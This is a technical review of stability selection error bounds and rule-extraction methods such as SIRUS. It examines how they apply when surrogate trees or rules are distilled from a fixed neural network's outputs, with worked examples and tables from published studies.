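The second refinement also rules out the flat stretch. A distribution f is r-concave, for negative r, if f raised to the power r is convex. The condition is strictest for r near zero and weakens to unimodality as r falls towards minus infinity. If the pairs gave independent results, the number of joint selections would follow a binomial distribution, which meets the condition for every negative r. But the pairs all divide the same rows, so their results are dependent, and Shah and Samworth found that r = −½ matched their simulations well. With this value, the worst-case tail falls roughly with the inverse square of the share. They assume r = −¼ for the selection frequency itself, which also gives a bound at thresholds below ½.

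The r-concave bound has no closed formula, so they computed it numerically and published tables. For p = 1,000, q = 50 and 50 pairs, the three bounds on the number of rarely selected items kept are:

| Threshold τ | No shape condition | Unimodal | r-concave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | none | 9.6 |
| 0.6 | 12.5 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.75 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

With the tighter bounds, an analyst can lower the threshold and keep more items for the same target. The bounds also help with small surrogates. When LIME chooses five of 30 features, the unimodal bound is 0.36 at τ = 0.9 and 2.2 at τ = 0.6, compared with 1.04 and 4.2 without a shape condition.

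Using more pairs makes the estimated selection frequencies more precise, but it can also break r-concavity, because the condition has to hold at every possible value of the share and more pairs create more values. This is one reason for stopping at 50 pairs.

### Do the shape conditions hold?

Shah and Samworth tested the r-concave bound in several hundred simulated settings, using linear and logistic models and varying the correlation between features. They first identified the rarely selected items by applying the base selector to 50,000 independent datasets, then ran each setting 500 times. The average number of rarely selected items kept exceeded the target in only one of the settings they report, where it was 1.034 against a target of 1.

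They also compared the method with an ideal version that knew the best threshold. In almost all settings, the method with the r-concave bound selected at least 75% as many relevant features as the ideal version. It did somewhat worse when neighbouring features had correlations of 0.75 or more, because selection probabilities then spread out between 0 and 1, which loosens the bound.

A test on real data used 1,908 genes to distinguish 40 colon tumours from 22 normal samples. With a target of 0.5 and q = 8, the original bound kept 1.1 genes on average and the r-concave bound kept 5.1. The error rate on held-out samples was about 21.7% with the original bound and 15.8% with the r-concave bound, so at least some of the extra genes were informative.

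Hofner and colleagues ran a separate test with boosting as the base selector. Boosting starts from a constant prediction. At each step, it fits each candidate separately to the remaining error and adds a small fraction of the best fit to the model, stopping once q different candidates have entered. A candidate can be a straight line, a smooth curve or an interaction, so boosting extends stability selection to effects that an ordinary lasso would miss. The error bounds need the same assumptions as before.

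Their simulations used between 100 and 1,000 features, with 2 to 8 relevant ones, and counted features as false if their true coefficient was zero, which is a harder test than counting rarely selected items. The average number of false selections exceeded the unimodal bound in 4 settings (1.2%) and the r-concave bound in 13 (4.0%). Selection under stronger shape conditions also found more of the relevant features.

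The two studies suggest that the unimodal condition is fairly safe and that the r-concave condition occasionally fails, usually by a small margin in Shah and Samworth's settings. But both studies drew normally distributed features and generated outcomes from linear or logistic models, so they are weaker evidence about a tree fitted to a network's outputs.

The choice of bound can matter a lot when there are few candidates. Hofner and colleagues also compared cell metabolism in 17 people with autism and 18 without, using 57 candidate effects, q = 10 and a target of one false selection. The unimodal bound required a threshold of 0.87 and the r-concave bound 0.69. Without a shape condition they report a threshold of 1, but even there the bound is 10²/57, or about 1.75, so no threshold could meet the target. Four amino acids appeared in every subsample and a fifth in 97%, so a threshold of 1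 excluded only the fifth.

### Smaller subsamples and random groups of features

Halves are not the only possible subsamples. Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard (2014), in *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates*, divide the rows into G disjoint groups and run the base selector on each. They prove bounds on both rarely selected and missed items for any G, again assuming only that the rows are independent draws from one distribution. If Gτ is a whole number and τ is above θ, the share of L_θ items that the procedure keeps is on average at most

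(G(1 − τ) + 1) × exp(−G × D(τ, θ))

where D(τ, θ) = τ log(τ/θ) + (1 − τ) log((1 − τ)/(1 − θ)) measures how far the threshold lies from θ. The bound falls exponentially as G grows. For 1,000 items with θ = 0.05 and τ = 0.75, it is 2.3 items with four groups and 0.004 with eight, against 5.0 for ordinary complementary pairs.

This comparison holds the selection probabilities fixed, but they would change in a dataset of fixed size. With eight groups, each fit uses only an eighth of the rows, so the base selector has less information and the selection probabilities of relevant and irrelevant items move closer together. In experiments, Beinrucker and colleagues found only small differences in accuracy between group sizes, and the clearest benefit was that each fit needed less memory. An analyst who can query the teacher could keep every group large by generating more inputs.

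They also tried dividing the features into random groups and running the base selector on one group at a time. They analysed this with a simple model in which each feature's observed score is its true score plus independent noise, and the selector picks the feature with the highest observed score. If the noise is heavy-tailed, so that extreme errors are fairly common, then with enough candidates the selector picks the feature with the largest error, which is no better than picking at random. Smaller groups help in that case. The problem does not arise with normally distributed noise. In their experiments, random groups generally improved selection unless the groups were too small.

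The model leaves out correlation between features. If a relevant feature and a null feature correlated with it fall into different groups, the selector may pick the null feature as a substitute, even if it would have ignored the null feature with both available.

### Choosing the threshold by prediction

A strict limit on false selections can leave no items selected. Werner (2022), in *Loss-guided Stability Selection*, therefore sets aside some rows for validation, tries a range of thresholds or a range of numbers of items to keep, and chooses the set that gives the best predictions on the validation rows. Fixing the number of items guarantees that the result is not empty. However, the analyst no longer fixes a limit on false selections in advance, and can calculate the original bound only afterwards, if the chosen threshold is above ½.

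Werner compared the two approaches on simulated data with 100 training rows and 1,000 features, of which five were relevant, most of them weak. For each dataset he ran ordinary stability selection with 30 combinations of q and the error target. About half of the combinations kept no features, and for roughly one dataset in ten, all 30 kept none. In one of the two weak-signal scenarios, the best of the 30 kept 0.7 features on average, of which 0.6 were relevant. The loss-guided version kept 3.2, of which 0.9 were relevant.

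It therefore selected about 0.3 more relevant features but also about 2.2 more false ones. That may be worthwhile for a model used only for prediction, but it seems a poor trade-off for explaining a teacher. From an empty result, the analyst at least learns that the evidence is too weak to name any feature.

### Integrated path stability selection

In *Integrated path stability selection*, Melikechi and Miller (2024) score an item on its whole stability path instead of only its highest point. In their preferred version, an item with selection frequency x at a given penalty scores (2x − 1)³ if x is at least ½ and zero otherwise. A frequency of 0.6 therefore scores 0.008, and a frequency of 0.9 scores 0.512. The method averages these scores over the range of penalties and keeps the item if the average reaches a threshold t. The analyst sets only a target for the expected number of false selections,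 which determines t.

Let q(λ) be the average number of items that the base selector picks at penalty λ. As the number of pairs grows, the bound approaches

E(V) ≤ (1/t) × average over penalties of q(λ)⁶/p⁵

With q = 50 and p = 1,000, q⁶/p⁵ is about 0.000016, while the q²/p of the original bound is 2.5. These values are not directly comparable because the two bounds use thresholds on different scales. With only one penalty and 50 pairs, t = 0.008 is equivalent to requiring a frequency of 0.6. At that threshold, the exact version of the new bound is 0.17 false selections, compared with 12.5 for the original bound.

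The improvement comes from a stronger assumption, not from averaging over penalties, since this example has only one penalty. For one, two and three complementary pairs from the same dataset, Melikechi and Miller assume that the probability of the base selector picking a given null item on all the halves is at most (q/p)², (q/p)⁴ and (q/p)⁶, respectively. Because these limits apply to null items, the method again bounds false selections, but it also brings back the kind of assumption that Shah and Samworth had dropped.

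Exchangeability and the guessing condition imply the limit for one pair, but not the limits for two and three pairs, because every pair divides the same rows. A null feature that correlates with the outcome by chance in one dataset tends to be picked on many halves of that dataset. By Jensen's inequality, the probability that it is picked on all six halves is at least π_k⁶, and is larger whenever its selection probability varies between datasets. A null item with π_k equal to q/p would therefore normally violate the assumption, which requires null items to have selection probabilities some way below the average.

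Melikechi and Miller acknowledge that their condition is unlikely to hold in general, especially when relevant and null features are highly correlated. But in their simulation with correlations of 0.9 between neighbouring features, only a small proportion of null features violated it within the range of penalties the method uses.

The integrated version also performs better in practice than the theory alone would suggest. In nearly all of 24 experiments with linear and logistic models, its average number of false selections was closer to the target than that of any earlier version, and it found more relevant features. In one dataset with 15 relevant features out of 200 and a target of one false selection, the original, unimodal and r-concave versions found 2, 2 and 3 relevant features. The integrated version found 8, with one false selection. On the colon data, with a target of 0.5 false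 selections, the four versions selected 1, 2, 7 and 16 genes, in the same order. A literature search supported a link to colon cancer for all 16, but this is weak evidence because there is no list of genes known to be irrelevant to compare them with.

*Nonparametric IPSS* (Melikechi, Dunson and Miller, 2024) extends the method to any procedure that gives each feature an importance score. The base selector picks every feature whose score reaches a cutoff, which replaces the penalty. The main versions use random forests and gradient boosting, which adds trees one after another to correct the remaining error. A feature's importance is the total reduction in impurity (for classes, the Gini index) at the splits that use it, averaged over the trees. The extension assumes no particular form for the relationship between features and outcome, but it still needs independent rows and the same condition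 on repeated selection.

The gain is largest where a linear selector fails. In one simulation, each relevant feature affected the outcome in the same way whether it was high or low, so it had no linear correlation with the outcome. The data had 500 rows and 500 features, of which 5 to 15 were relevant. The target false discovery rate (the average share of false items among those selected) was 10%. The boosting version found 70% of the relevant features and the forest version found 40%. The other methods with error control, including the lasso version and ordinary stability selection with boosting, found almost none.

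Melikechi and colleagues report that the method runs in under 20 seconds on 500 rows and 5,000 features, so running time is unlikely to rule it out for a surrogate. However, an importance score adds up every split on a feature, wherever the cut points fall, so the method can select features but not the individual splits or rules of a tree.

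## Splits and rules as items that can recur

Selecting splits and rules by how often they recur requires defining when two of them count as the same. A feature is the same column of the data in every subsample, but a split also has a cut point. A tree that splits at "age above 59.5" on one subsample may split at "age above 60.5" on the next.

### Why an exact split does not recur

CART usually places a cut halfway between two neighbouring values in the data. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019), in *SIRUS*, point out that when a feature is continuous, two independent samples share a cut point with probability zero. Lists of rules taken from trees grown on the two samples therefore have no rules in common, even if they describe almost the same regions.

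Subsampling a single dataset helps only a little. The same cut can recur across half-samples, but only in those that contain both of the rows that define it, which is about a quarter of them. The selection probability of an exact cut is therefore at most about 0.25, so stability selection with a threshold above ½ would drop practically every split on a continuous feature, however strong the underlying pattern.

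Binary features don't have this problem because they have only one possible cut. For continuous features, the analyst must either ignore the cut point or round it. Signed iterative random forests, an earlier method that Bénard and colleagues discuss, record only whether high or low values of a feature matter. Bénard and colleagues object that a rule without a number is hard to act on, so they round the cut points.

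### How SIRUS builds a rule list

SIRUS (Stable and Interpretable RUle Set) turns the nodes of a random forest into rules and keeps the most frequent ones. Let m be the number of equal-sized groups into which the quantiles divide each feature, usually 10. The classification version works as follows:

1. Compute the quantiles of every feature over the whole dataset. With m = 10 there are nine possible cut points per feature.
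2. Draw rows at random with replacement and grow a tree on them. At each node, consider only a random third of the features and only cuts at the quantiles.
3. Write each node as a path, which is a set of triples (feature, quantile, side). For example, (6, 4, left) means that feature 6 is below its fourth quantile.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for thousands of trees, and keep every path that appears in more than a share p₀ of them.
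5. Remove any rule that is a linear combination of more frequent rules.
6. Average the predictions of the remaining rules.

Each rule gives two predictions: the share of positive cases among the rows that meet its conditions, and the share among all other rows. The two branches of a tree's first split therefore produce the same rule, and step 5 removes the duplicate. If all six paths in a tree with two levels of splits pass the threshold, only three remain after step 5.

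SIRUS stops growing trees when two runs on the same dataset would share 95% of their rules on average. This typically takes about 5,000 trees, compared with 500 in an ordinary forest.

Bénard and colleagues illustrate the method with data on 887 passengers of the Titanic, of whom 39% survived. SIRUS returned seven rules, six of which are:

| Condition | Survival if it holds | Survival otherwise |
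|---|---|---|
| Male | 19% | 74% |
| First or second class | 56% | 24% |
| First or second class, and female | 95% | 25% |
| Fare below £10.50 | 20% | 50% |
| No parents or children aboard | 35% | 51% |
| Second or third class, and male | 14% | 64% |

The seventh rule also concerns male passengers and gives survival rates of 16% and 72%. For a woman in first class with an expensive ticket and no parents or children aboard, the seven predictions are 74%, 56%, 95%, 50%, 35%, 64% and 72%, which average 64%. That is far below the 95% survival rate for women in the upper two classes, so the average is better for ranking passengers than for estimating their chances of survival. It ranks them fairly well, putting a victim above a survivor in about 17% of pairs, compared with 13% for a full random forest.

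### Measuring and proving stability

Bénard and colleagues compare two rule lists, A and B, with the Dice-Sorensen index:

D = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The index is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Two lists of seven rules that share five score 0.71. Partial overlap scores higher on this index than on the Jaccard index. For example, two lists of five that share two items score 0.4 instead of 0.25.

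They prove that the index for lists from two independent samples approaches 1 as the number of rows grows, under these conditions:

- The number of trees grows without limit.
- The number of rows drawn for each tree also grows without limit, but becomes a vanishing share of the dataset.
- The features have a joint density that is positive everywhere, and each feature's own density is continuous, bounded and positive.
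- p₀ does not exactly equal the limiting frequency of any path.

The proof depends on the grid, which makes the number of possible paths finite. With enough rows and trees, the frequency of each path settles at a fixed value. Because that value is not exactly the threshold p₀, each path falls either above or below it, and every large sample gives the same list.

The theorem doesn't give the number of rows needed, which may be very large for a rule whose limiting frequency is close to p₀. Its assumptions also differ from practice. Each tree's rows must be drawn without replacement, and the density condition excludes categorical features such as sex and class, which supply most of the Titanic rules.

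### Stability and accuracy in practice

Bénard and colleagues compared SIRUS with six other tree and rule methods on 19 public datasets. When they measured stability, they put continuous features on the same ten-quantile grid for every method. SIRUS had the best average rank for stability, at 1.9, ahead of Bayesian rule lists at 2.8. Since every method used the grid, the grid alone cannot explain the lead, which Bénard and colleagues attribute mainly to selecting rules by frequency. SIRUS ranked third for accuracy, with an average rank of 2.8. RuleFit, which takes rules from boosted trees and chooses among them with the lasso, ranked first at 1.4.

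On three datasets, Bayesian rule lists were more stable and more accurate than SIRUS. On data about liver disorders, a method called CBA had a stability of 0.91, compared with 0.58 for SIRUS, but CBA's ranking error was 0.48, barely better than guessing.

A version for numerical outcomes followed in Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction*. It gives each rule a non-negative weight instead of taking a plain average. Stability ranged from 0.58 to 0.96 across eight datasets, compared with 0.18 to 0.59 for RuleFit. Four of the eight show what the extra stability cost. Error here means the share of variance that the model leaves unexplained:

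| Dataset | RuleFit: rules | RuleFit: stability | RuleFit: error | SIRUS: rules | SIRUS: stability | SIRUS: error | Single tree: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Machine | 44 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 9 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Housing | 54 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Abalone | 58 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

On the diabetes data, SIRUS's short, stable rule list lost almost no accuracy. On the housing and abalone data, it predicted worse than even a single pruned tree. Allowing about 50 rules cut the housing error to 0.20, but stability on the datasets dropped to around 0.5.

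These stability scores are also easier to achieve than the definition suggests. Bénard and colleagues had no second independent sample, so they compared lists from the ten training sets of a cross-validation. Any two of those sets share eight-ninths of their rows, whereas complementary pairs share none.

### Rule frequencies below one half

SIRUS's threshold p₀ looks like the threshold τ of stability selection, but its typical values are much lower. p₀ was 0.04 for data on semiconductor production and 0.072 for the computer hardware data in the table ("Machine"). In an example on Los Angeles ozone levels, the 11 selected rules had frequencies from 0.29 down to 0.039. The main bounds on false selections require a threshold above ½, so they do not apply to any of these lists. The r-concave bound allows somewhat lower thresholds, but it requires complementary pairs, which SIRUS does not use.

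A rule with a low frequency is not necessarily weak. The ozone data have nine features, and each node considers a random three of them, so any given feature is available at the top of only a third of the trees. A rule with one condition can therefore have a frequency of at most about 0.33, and no rule can reach ½ with this setting. The most frequent ozone rule, "temperature below 65°F", reached 0.29, so about 87% of the trees that could start with temperature did so at exactly that cut.

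To control error, an analyst could treat SIRUS as the base selector, run it on both halves of each complementary pair, and count how often each path passes p₀. Shah and Samworth's theorem would cover this procedure, provided the analyst fixed the cut points in advance. Counting paths before removing redundant rules would be better, because which of several overlapping rules remains depends on their ranking in that half.

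### SIRUS on a teacher's answers

Bénard and colleagues developed SIRUS as an alternative to black-box models and tested it on measured outcomes. SIRUS would produce a surrogate if it were applied to pseudo-labels, and the surrogate's error would measure its fidelity. The published accuracy figures do not show how high that fidelity would be.

Distillation makes it easier to define a recurring split. SIRUS recomputes its quantiles on each dataset, so "fare below the fourth quantile" can refer to a different number of pounds in each sample. In distillation, the analyst knows the sampler and can compute the quantiles once, from a very large number of inputs, then use the same numerical cuts every time. These inputs do not need pseudo-labels.

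Zhou and colleagues fixed their cuts differently when they built approximation trees in 2018. They considered only the midpoints between neighbouring values among the original training rows that reach the node, which are the cuts a tree grown on those data could have used. The candidates then do not depend on which queries the sampler draws, so an exact split can recur. However, there can be very many candidates. For a depression questionnaire with 88 questions and 836 patients, the most common tree appeared in 86 of 100 repetitions, even with up to 500,000 queries per split. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the number of questions and cut points may have made the best splits indistinguishable, and that a shorter list of candidates chosen beforehand could help.

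A coarse grid can reduce fidelity if the teacher's output changes sharply between two cut points. Restricting an ordinary forest to ten quantiles barely changed its error on most of the datasets in the two SIRUS papers, but on the hardware data the unexplained variance rose from 0.13 to 0.24. With a single cut at each feature's median, the ranking error on a spam dataset rose from 0.01 to 0.14. Measuring the surrogate's fidelity on a finer grid would show whether the chosen grid is too coarse.

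Distillation also makes stability easier to measure. The analyst can query the teacher on a second independent sample and compute the Dice-Sorensen index as defined, instead of relying on overlapping training sets. If the sampler adds Gaussian noise to continuous features, it also satisfies the theorem's density condition.

### Why splits and rules are not exchangeable

Exchangeability, which the original bound of Meinshausen and Bühlmann requires, is already doubtful for features, and trees violate it by construction.

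A split below the top of a tree can appear only if the splits above it have already appeared, so two rules with the same irrelevant condition could have very different selection probabilities. For example, if a teacher ignores feature z, the rule "temperature below 65°F and z below its median" would still have many chances to appear in the ozone forest, because "temperature below 65°F" is the first split in 29% of the trees. A rule that combined the same condition on z with a rarely used first split would have almost no chance to appear.

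This dependence on earlier splits also explains why SIRUS rarely keeps long rules. Bénard and colleagues estimate that with 100 features and a ten-quantile grid, there are about a thousand possible rules with one condition, a million with two and 10 billion with three. When they allowed three levels of splits, rules with three conditions appeared in the final lists for only four of the 19 datasets.

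Neighbouring cuts have the opposite problem, because they compete. A node holds only one split, so a tree that cuts a feature at one quantile cannot also cut it at the next quantile at the same node. The ozone list includes cuts on the height of the temperature inversion at 2,110 and 2,960, with frequencies of 0.060 and 0.058. In stability selection, this competition can hide a strong effect. If a boundary lies midway between two grid points, and the base selector picks one on 48% of half-samples and the other on another 48%, it finds the boundary 96% of the time, but neither split passes a threshold above ½. Treating adjacent cuts as one item would solve this, as long as the analyst chose the groups before looking at the frequencies.

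Some paths always occur together, such as the left and right branches of a tree's first split. Two different first splits never occur in the same tree. Relabelling one of the branches as an unrelated path would change the joint distribution.

Even the choice of feature can be biased. Herbinger and colleagues define splitting as unbiased if each of the p features has probability 1/p of being selected when none is related to the outcome. An algorithm that tries every split, as CART does, can violate this because a feature with nine possible cuts has nine chances to look useful by luck, while a binary feature has one. Bénard and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, SIRUS tends to produce irrelevant rules from categorical features with many categories. Some tree algorithms reduce the bias by first choosing the feature with a statistical test and then searching for its best cut.

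For these reasons, Shah and Samworth's bound, which does not require exchangeability, is safer for splits and rules. But it still depends on which items the analyst counts as candidates.

### Padding the list of candidates

Suppose that a base selector picks an average of q = 6 out of p = 100 features, and that the threshold is τ = 0.9. The 2010 bound on the expected number of false selections is

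6² / (100 × 0.8) = 0.45

Adding 900 constant columns changes none of the selections, because a constant column cannot improve a fit and the base selector never picks one. But p is now 1,000, so the formula gives 0.045, a tenth of its earlier value. This apparent improvement is spurious because the constant columns have a selection probability of zero and the other null features do not, so exchangeability fails and the theorem no longer justifies the smaller number.

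Shah and Samworth's bound remains valid, but it covers fewer of the original items. With θ = q/p, padding lowers the cutoff on selection probability from 0.06 to 0.006. Suppose the six picks are always five relevant features and one of the other 95 at random. Each of those 95 then has a selection probability of about 0.0105. The guarantee covers all 95 before the padding, but afterwards it covers only the 900 constant columns, which could never have been selected.

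The remedy is to choose θ directly so that it does not shrink as p grows. At θ = 0.06, the bound is 0.06 × 6/0.8 = 0.45 with or without the extra columns.

Defining items as splits or rules has much the same effect as adding constant columns to a surrogate. With 100 features and nine cuts each, there are 900 candidate splits, and a selector that picks six of them has a nominal bound of 0.05 at τ = 0.9. A grid with 99 cuts per feature has 9,900 candidates and a bound below 0.005, although the finer grid adds no evidence. With a million candidate rules, the bound is 0.000045. Most of those rules would practically never appear in a tree, so such a small bound gives very little information about the rules that do.

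Adding columns that the trees can select is a more meaningful test. In their 2020 experiments, Bénard and colleagues added three randomly shuffled copies of every feature, and the trees could split on these copies as well as on the real features. Stability changed by no more than 0.04 on seven of the eight datasets. On the eighth, where SIRUS used a single rule, it fell from 0.96 to 0.78.

### Coarser definitions of sameness

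An analyst can also compare only which features the trees use and where, ignoring the cut points instead of rounding them. In their work on reproducible distillation, Zhou and colleagues treat two trees as the same if they have the same feature at each node. The four most common mammography trees had frequencies of 44%, 20%, 18% and 9% under this definition.

However, the first and third of these trees are logically the same. One splits first on whether the mass has an irregular shape and then on whether its margin is circumscribed (well defined), and the other makes these two splits in reverse order. Both then split each of the four resulting groups on the same third feature. All the features are binary, so the cut points cannot differ. The second and fourth trees are also reorderings of each other. If order does not matter, the four trees reduce to two, with frequencies of 62% and 29%.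 Much of the apparent instability in this example therefore comes from counting reordered trees as different.

Comparing the final regions avoids the problem of order. Herbinger and colleagues did this for surrogate trees with a linear model in each leaf, using the Rand index, which is the share of input pairs that two trees either both place in the same leaf or both separate. They compared only trees with equal numbers of leaves, because the number of leaves affects the index. Two unrelated divisions into four equal groups would score about 0.63, and two into sixteen about 0.88. Trees with a high score may still use different features, since splits on two strongly correlated features can produce almost the same groups.

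Their results also show that a less biased choice of features does not always give more stable trees. When the teacher's behaviour changed abruptly between subgroups, SLIM, which searches all splits, produced four leaves in all 100 repetitions. MOB and CTree, two of the algorithms that first choose the feature with a test, produced more leaves, and the number varied widely. When the effects changed smoothly, MOB and CTree tended to be more stable.

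Comparing predictions is coarser still and is a poor measure of stability for surrogates. Two surrogates that each match the teacher's class on 95% of inputs must agree with each other on at least 90%, even if they share no splits.

Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, propose a distance that uses the cut points but ignores the order of the splits. They describe each path to a leaf by the range of values it allows for every feature and by the class it predicts. For two paths a and b with numerical features, the distance is

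d(a, b) = Σⱼ (|uⱼᵃ − uⱼᵇ| + |lⱼᵃ − lⱼᵇ|) / (2Rⱼ) + c × [the predicted classes differ]

Here u and l are the upper and lower limits on feature j, R is the feature's full range, and c sets the weight of a difference in class. An optimisation program pairs the paths of the two trees to minimise the total distance, and adds a penalty for any path left over. If two trees each split once on the same feature, at 50 and 57 on a scale from 0 to 100, and predict the same classes, each pair of paths contributes 0.035 and the distance is 0.07. An exact comparison would count the two splits as completely different.

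They tested the distance on medical data about tumour recurrence by training a tree on half the data and retraining it on all of it. With ordinary cross-validation, the tree shrank from four levels to two and from five features to two. The distance between the two trees was 11.21% of the theoretical maximum, which is a larger change than it sounds because the maximum is a very loose upper bound. Even moving thresholds by half their range on average gave a typical distance of only 12.5%.

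A distance between whole trees can help an analyst choose a representative tree, but it does not identify which splits to keep, so it provides no selection frequencies and no bound on false selections. Bertsimas and Digalakis trained many trees on the first part of the data and many more on all of it. They then chose a tree from the second collection by weighing its accuracy against its average distance from the trees in the first. On the tumour data, this reduced the distance after retraining to 0.18%, with the same features and one slightly shifted cut. Across six medical datasets, stability improved by 38% on average, while predictive power fell by 4.6%.

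## Which assumptions hold when a fixed network supplies the labels

The bounds on false selections come from work on measured data, where outcomes are noisy and collecting more is expensive or impossible. In distillation, the teacher returns an output for any input, and the same input always gets the same output. This makes some of the assumptions easy to satisfy, but others become hard even to state. The analysis treats the teacher as fixed throughout, although a retrained network would give different outputs for the same queries.

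### Independence depends on the query scheme

The theorem of Shah and Samworth has one assumption, that the rows are independent draws from a single distribution. In distillation, a row is an input x together with its pseudo-label F(x). If the sampler draws the inputs independently, the rows are independent too, because each pseudo-label depends only on its own input. LIME satisfies the assumption when it generates points around a single patient, since the weight it gives a point also depends only on that point. Other ways of choosing inputs do not always satisfy it:

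| Query scheme | Are the rows independent? | What to subsample |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws from a fixed sampler | Yes, given the teacher and the sampler | Single queries |
| Held-out inputs, labelled by the teacher | Yes, if they played no part in training | Single inputs |
| Training inputs, relabelled by the teacher | No, because the teacher depends on them | No choice of subsample restores independence |
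| Several perturbations of each original row | No, because perturbations of one row are alike | Whole rows, each with all its perturbations |
| Adaptive queries, placed according to earlier answers | No | Nothing; rerun the full procedure instead |

The teacher can depend slightly on held-out inputs if they were used for validation, because engineers often stop training when the validation error stops falling.

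The problem with training inputs is clearest when the teacher begins by subtracting the training mean from each input, as many do. Fixing the teacher then fixes the training mean, so if one half of the training inputs averages above it, the other half must average below it, and the halves are not independent given the teacher. This effect is tiny with thousands of rows. Memorisation is more serious, because a network that has memorised its training data returns something close to the recorded outcomes at those inputs, including their noise, and a surrogate fitted there partly describes the noise.

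*Interpretable AI with local distillation* (Craig, Huang and Panigrahi, 2026) avoids this by using out-of-fold predictions, so each training row's prediction comes from a teacher fitted without that row. The method fits a small linear model for every new case. It fits this model mostly to real outcomes, so the model is not a pure surrogate. The teacher sets each row's weight and supplies one pseudo-label, for the new case.

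They prove a limit on how much a feature's selection probability can change when one training outcome changes. The limit is proportional to

1/√n + L/n^¼

where n is the effective number of rows that inform the fit, and L is the most that the teacher's prediction can change per unit change in one outcome. A pretrained teacher that never uses the training rows has L = 0, so the second term disappears. In their example on the fuel economy of cars, the median n is 141, which makes 1/√n about 0.08 and 1/n^¼ about 0.29. Unless L is small, most of the possible instability comes through the teacher. (This is a limit on sensitivity, not on false selections.)

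Craig and colleagues chose not to subsample, partly because a teacher that depends on the sampled rows would have to make new predictions for each subsample. One of their teachers, TabPFN, uses the training rows as context for every prediction, so a teacher of this kind is fixed only if those rows stay the same.

An analyst who has only the training inputs can still get independent rows by drawing from those inputs at random with replacement. The rows are independent conditional on the training inputs and the teacher, so the selection probabilities describe those inputs rather than the population they came from.

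If a sampler picks an original row at random for every query and then adds noise, the queries are independent draws given the original data. Suppose instead that an analyst makes exactly 50 perturbations of each of 200 rows and splits the 10,000 queries at random. Each row then contributes about 25 queries to each half, so a feature that looks useful only in those 200 rows will tend to be selected in both halves. Keeping all perturbations of a row in the same half prevents this, provided the teacher did not train on those rows. The sample size for the theorem is then 200, not 10,000.

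Adaptive schemes place new queries where the current surrogate fits worst, or keep adding queries until the result appears to have converged. Later inputs then depend on earlier labels, so random halves of the collected data are not independent. The analyst can instead run the whole procedure twice with separate random draws and use the two independent runs in place of a complementary pair.

If the network runs batch normalisation in training mode, each pseudo-label depends on the other inputs in its batch, because the network rescales each input using averages over the batch. Dropout, which switches off units at random, makes the pseudo-labels noisy but leaves the rows independent if every query gets its own random draw.

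Fresh runs also exclude rarely selected items much more reliably than subsamples do. If an item has a selection probability of 0.05 and the base selector runs on 20 separate sets of queries, the chance that it picks the item in at least 12 of them, for a frequency of 0.6, is about 2 in 100 billion. Even with 1,000 such items, the expected number kept is about 0.00000002, compared with 12.5 under the theorem for complementary pairs. When queries are easy to run, an analyst can therefore almost eliminate items that the selector picks only occasionally. It is harder to tell whether the items it picks often are the right ones.

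### Variation without noise

None of the proofs requires noisy labels. Shah and Samworth's rows can be of any kind, and a label can be an exact function of its input. Selections still vary in that case, even though querying the teacher twice on the same 100 inputs gives the same 100 labels, and the lasso would return the same surrogate.

The variation comes from the inputs, in combination with the surrogate's misfit. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, split an outcome into the best linear approximation, a nonlinear remainder η and noise. A deterministic teacher has no noise, which leaves

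F(x) = β₀ + βx + η(x)

Two sets of five points can lie exactly on the same curve and still have different best-fitting lines, because each set samples different parts of the curve. If the points lie exactly on a straight line, both fits recover that line.

A small example gives the size of the effect. Let the teacher be f(x) = x², let the sampler draw x uniformly between 0 and 1, and let the surrogate be a straight line. The best line is x − 1/6, with a slope of 1 and a fidelity of R² = 0.94. For m queries, the formula of Buja and colleagues gives the variance of the fitted slope as approximately

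E[(x − ½)² η(x)²] / (m × Var(x)²)

With u = x − ½, the remainder is η = u² − 1/12, so the expectation in the numerator is 1/448 − 1/480 + 1/1728, or about 0.00073. The variance of x is 1/12, so the slope's standard deviation is about 0.32/√m, or 0.03 for 100 queries, even though the labels have no noise.

The textbook standard error for a regression slope is 0.26/√m here, about a fifth too small. The formula treats the misfit as noise of the same size everywhere, but in this example the misfit is largest at the two ends of the interval, where points have the most influence on the slope. An analyst who judges a surrogate's coefficients by ordinary regression output can therefore be overconfident, even though the labels are exact.

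Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations — Part II*, extend this to other fitted models, including penalised ones such as the lasso. They call a quantity well specified if its target value does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. The random choice of inputs adds no variation to a well-specified quantity but generally does to others.

By this definition, a lasso coefficient is usually misspecified even when the teacher is exactly linear. With one feature and a positive true slope b, the lasso's coefficient is

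b − λ / (2 Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²)

or zero if this is negative. The penalty takes away more when the sampled inputs happen to lie close together, so a weak feature can enter on one set of queries and drop out on the next.

Sparsity also causes misfit. Suppose F = x₁ + x₂ and the sampler draws both inputs independently from the same distribution. A surrogate limited to one feature will pick each input half the time, however many queries it gets, and the omitted input acts like noise. A five-term surrogate will therefore misfit a teacher that uses dozens of inputs, even if the teacher is linear.

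### The guessing condition can fail, usually at little cost

The 2010 bound assumes that the base selector does no worse than random guessing. This assumption can fail with a fixed teacher even when the inputs are independent. Suppose the teacher outputs 1 when x₁ is between −0.1 and 0.1, and 0 otherwise, and the sampler draws every input uniformly between −1 and 1. Because the function is symmetric, x₁ has no linear correlation with the output, just like the inputs the teacher ignores. The lasso can then select features only by chance correlations in the sample.

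The chance covariance with the output is typically about 0.17/√m for an ignored input but only 0.06/√m for x₁, because the output is 1 only where x₁ is close to zero and so adds little to the covariance. The lasso will therefore pick x₁, the only relevant input, less often than any irrelevant one.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann remarked in the 2009 version of their paper that without this condition their results hold with "slightly weaker constants". In the worst case, the base selector picks no relevant items at all. The proof still works if the size of the null set, |N|, replaces p:

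E(V) ≤ q² / (|N|(2τ − 1))

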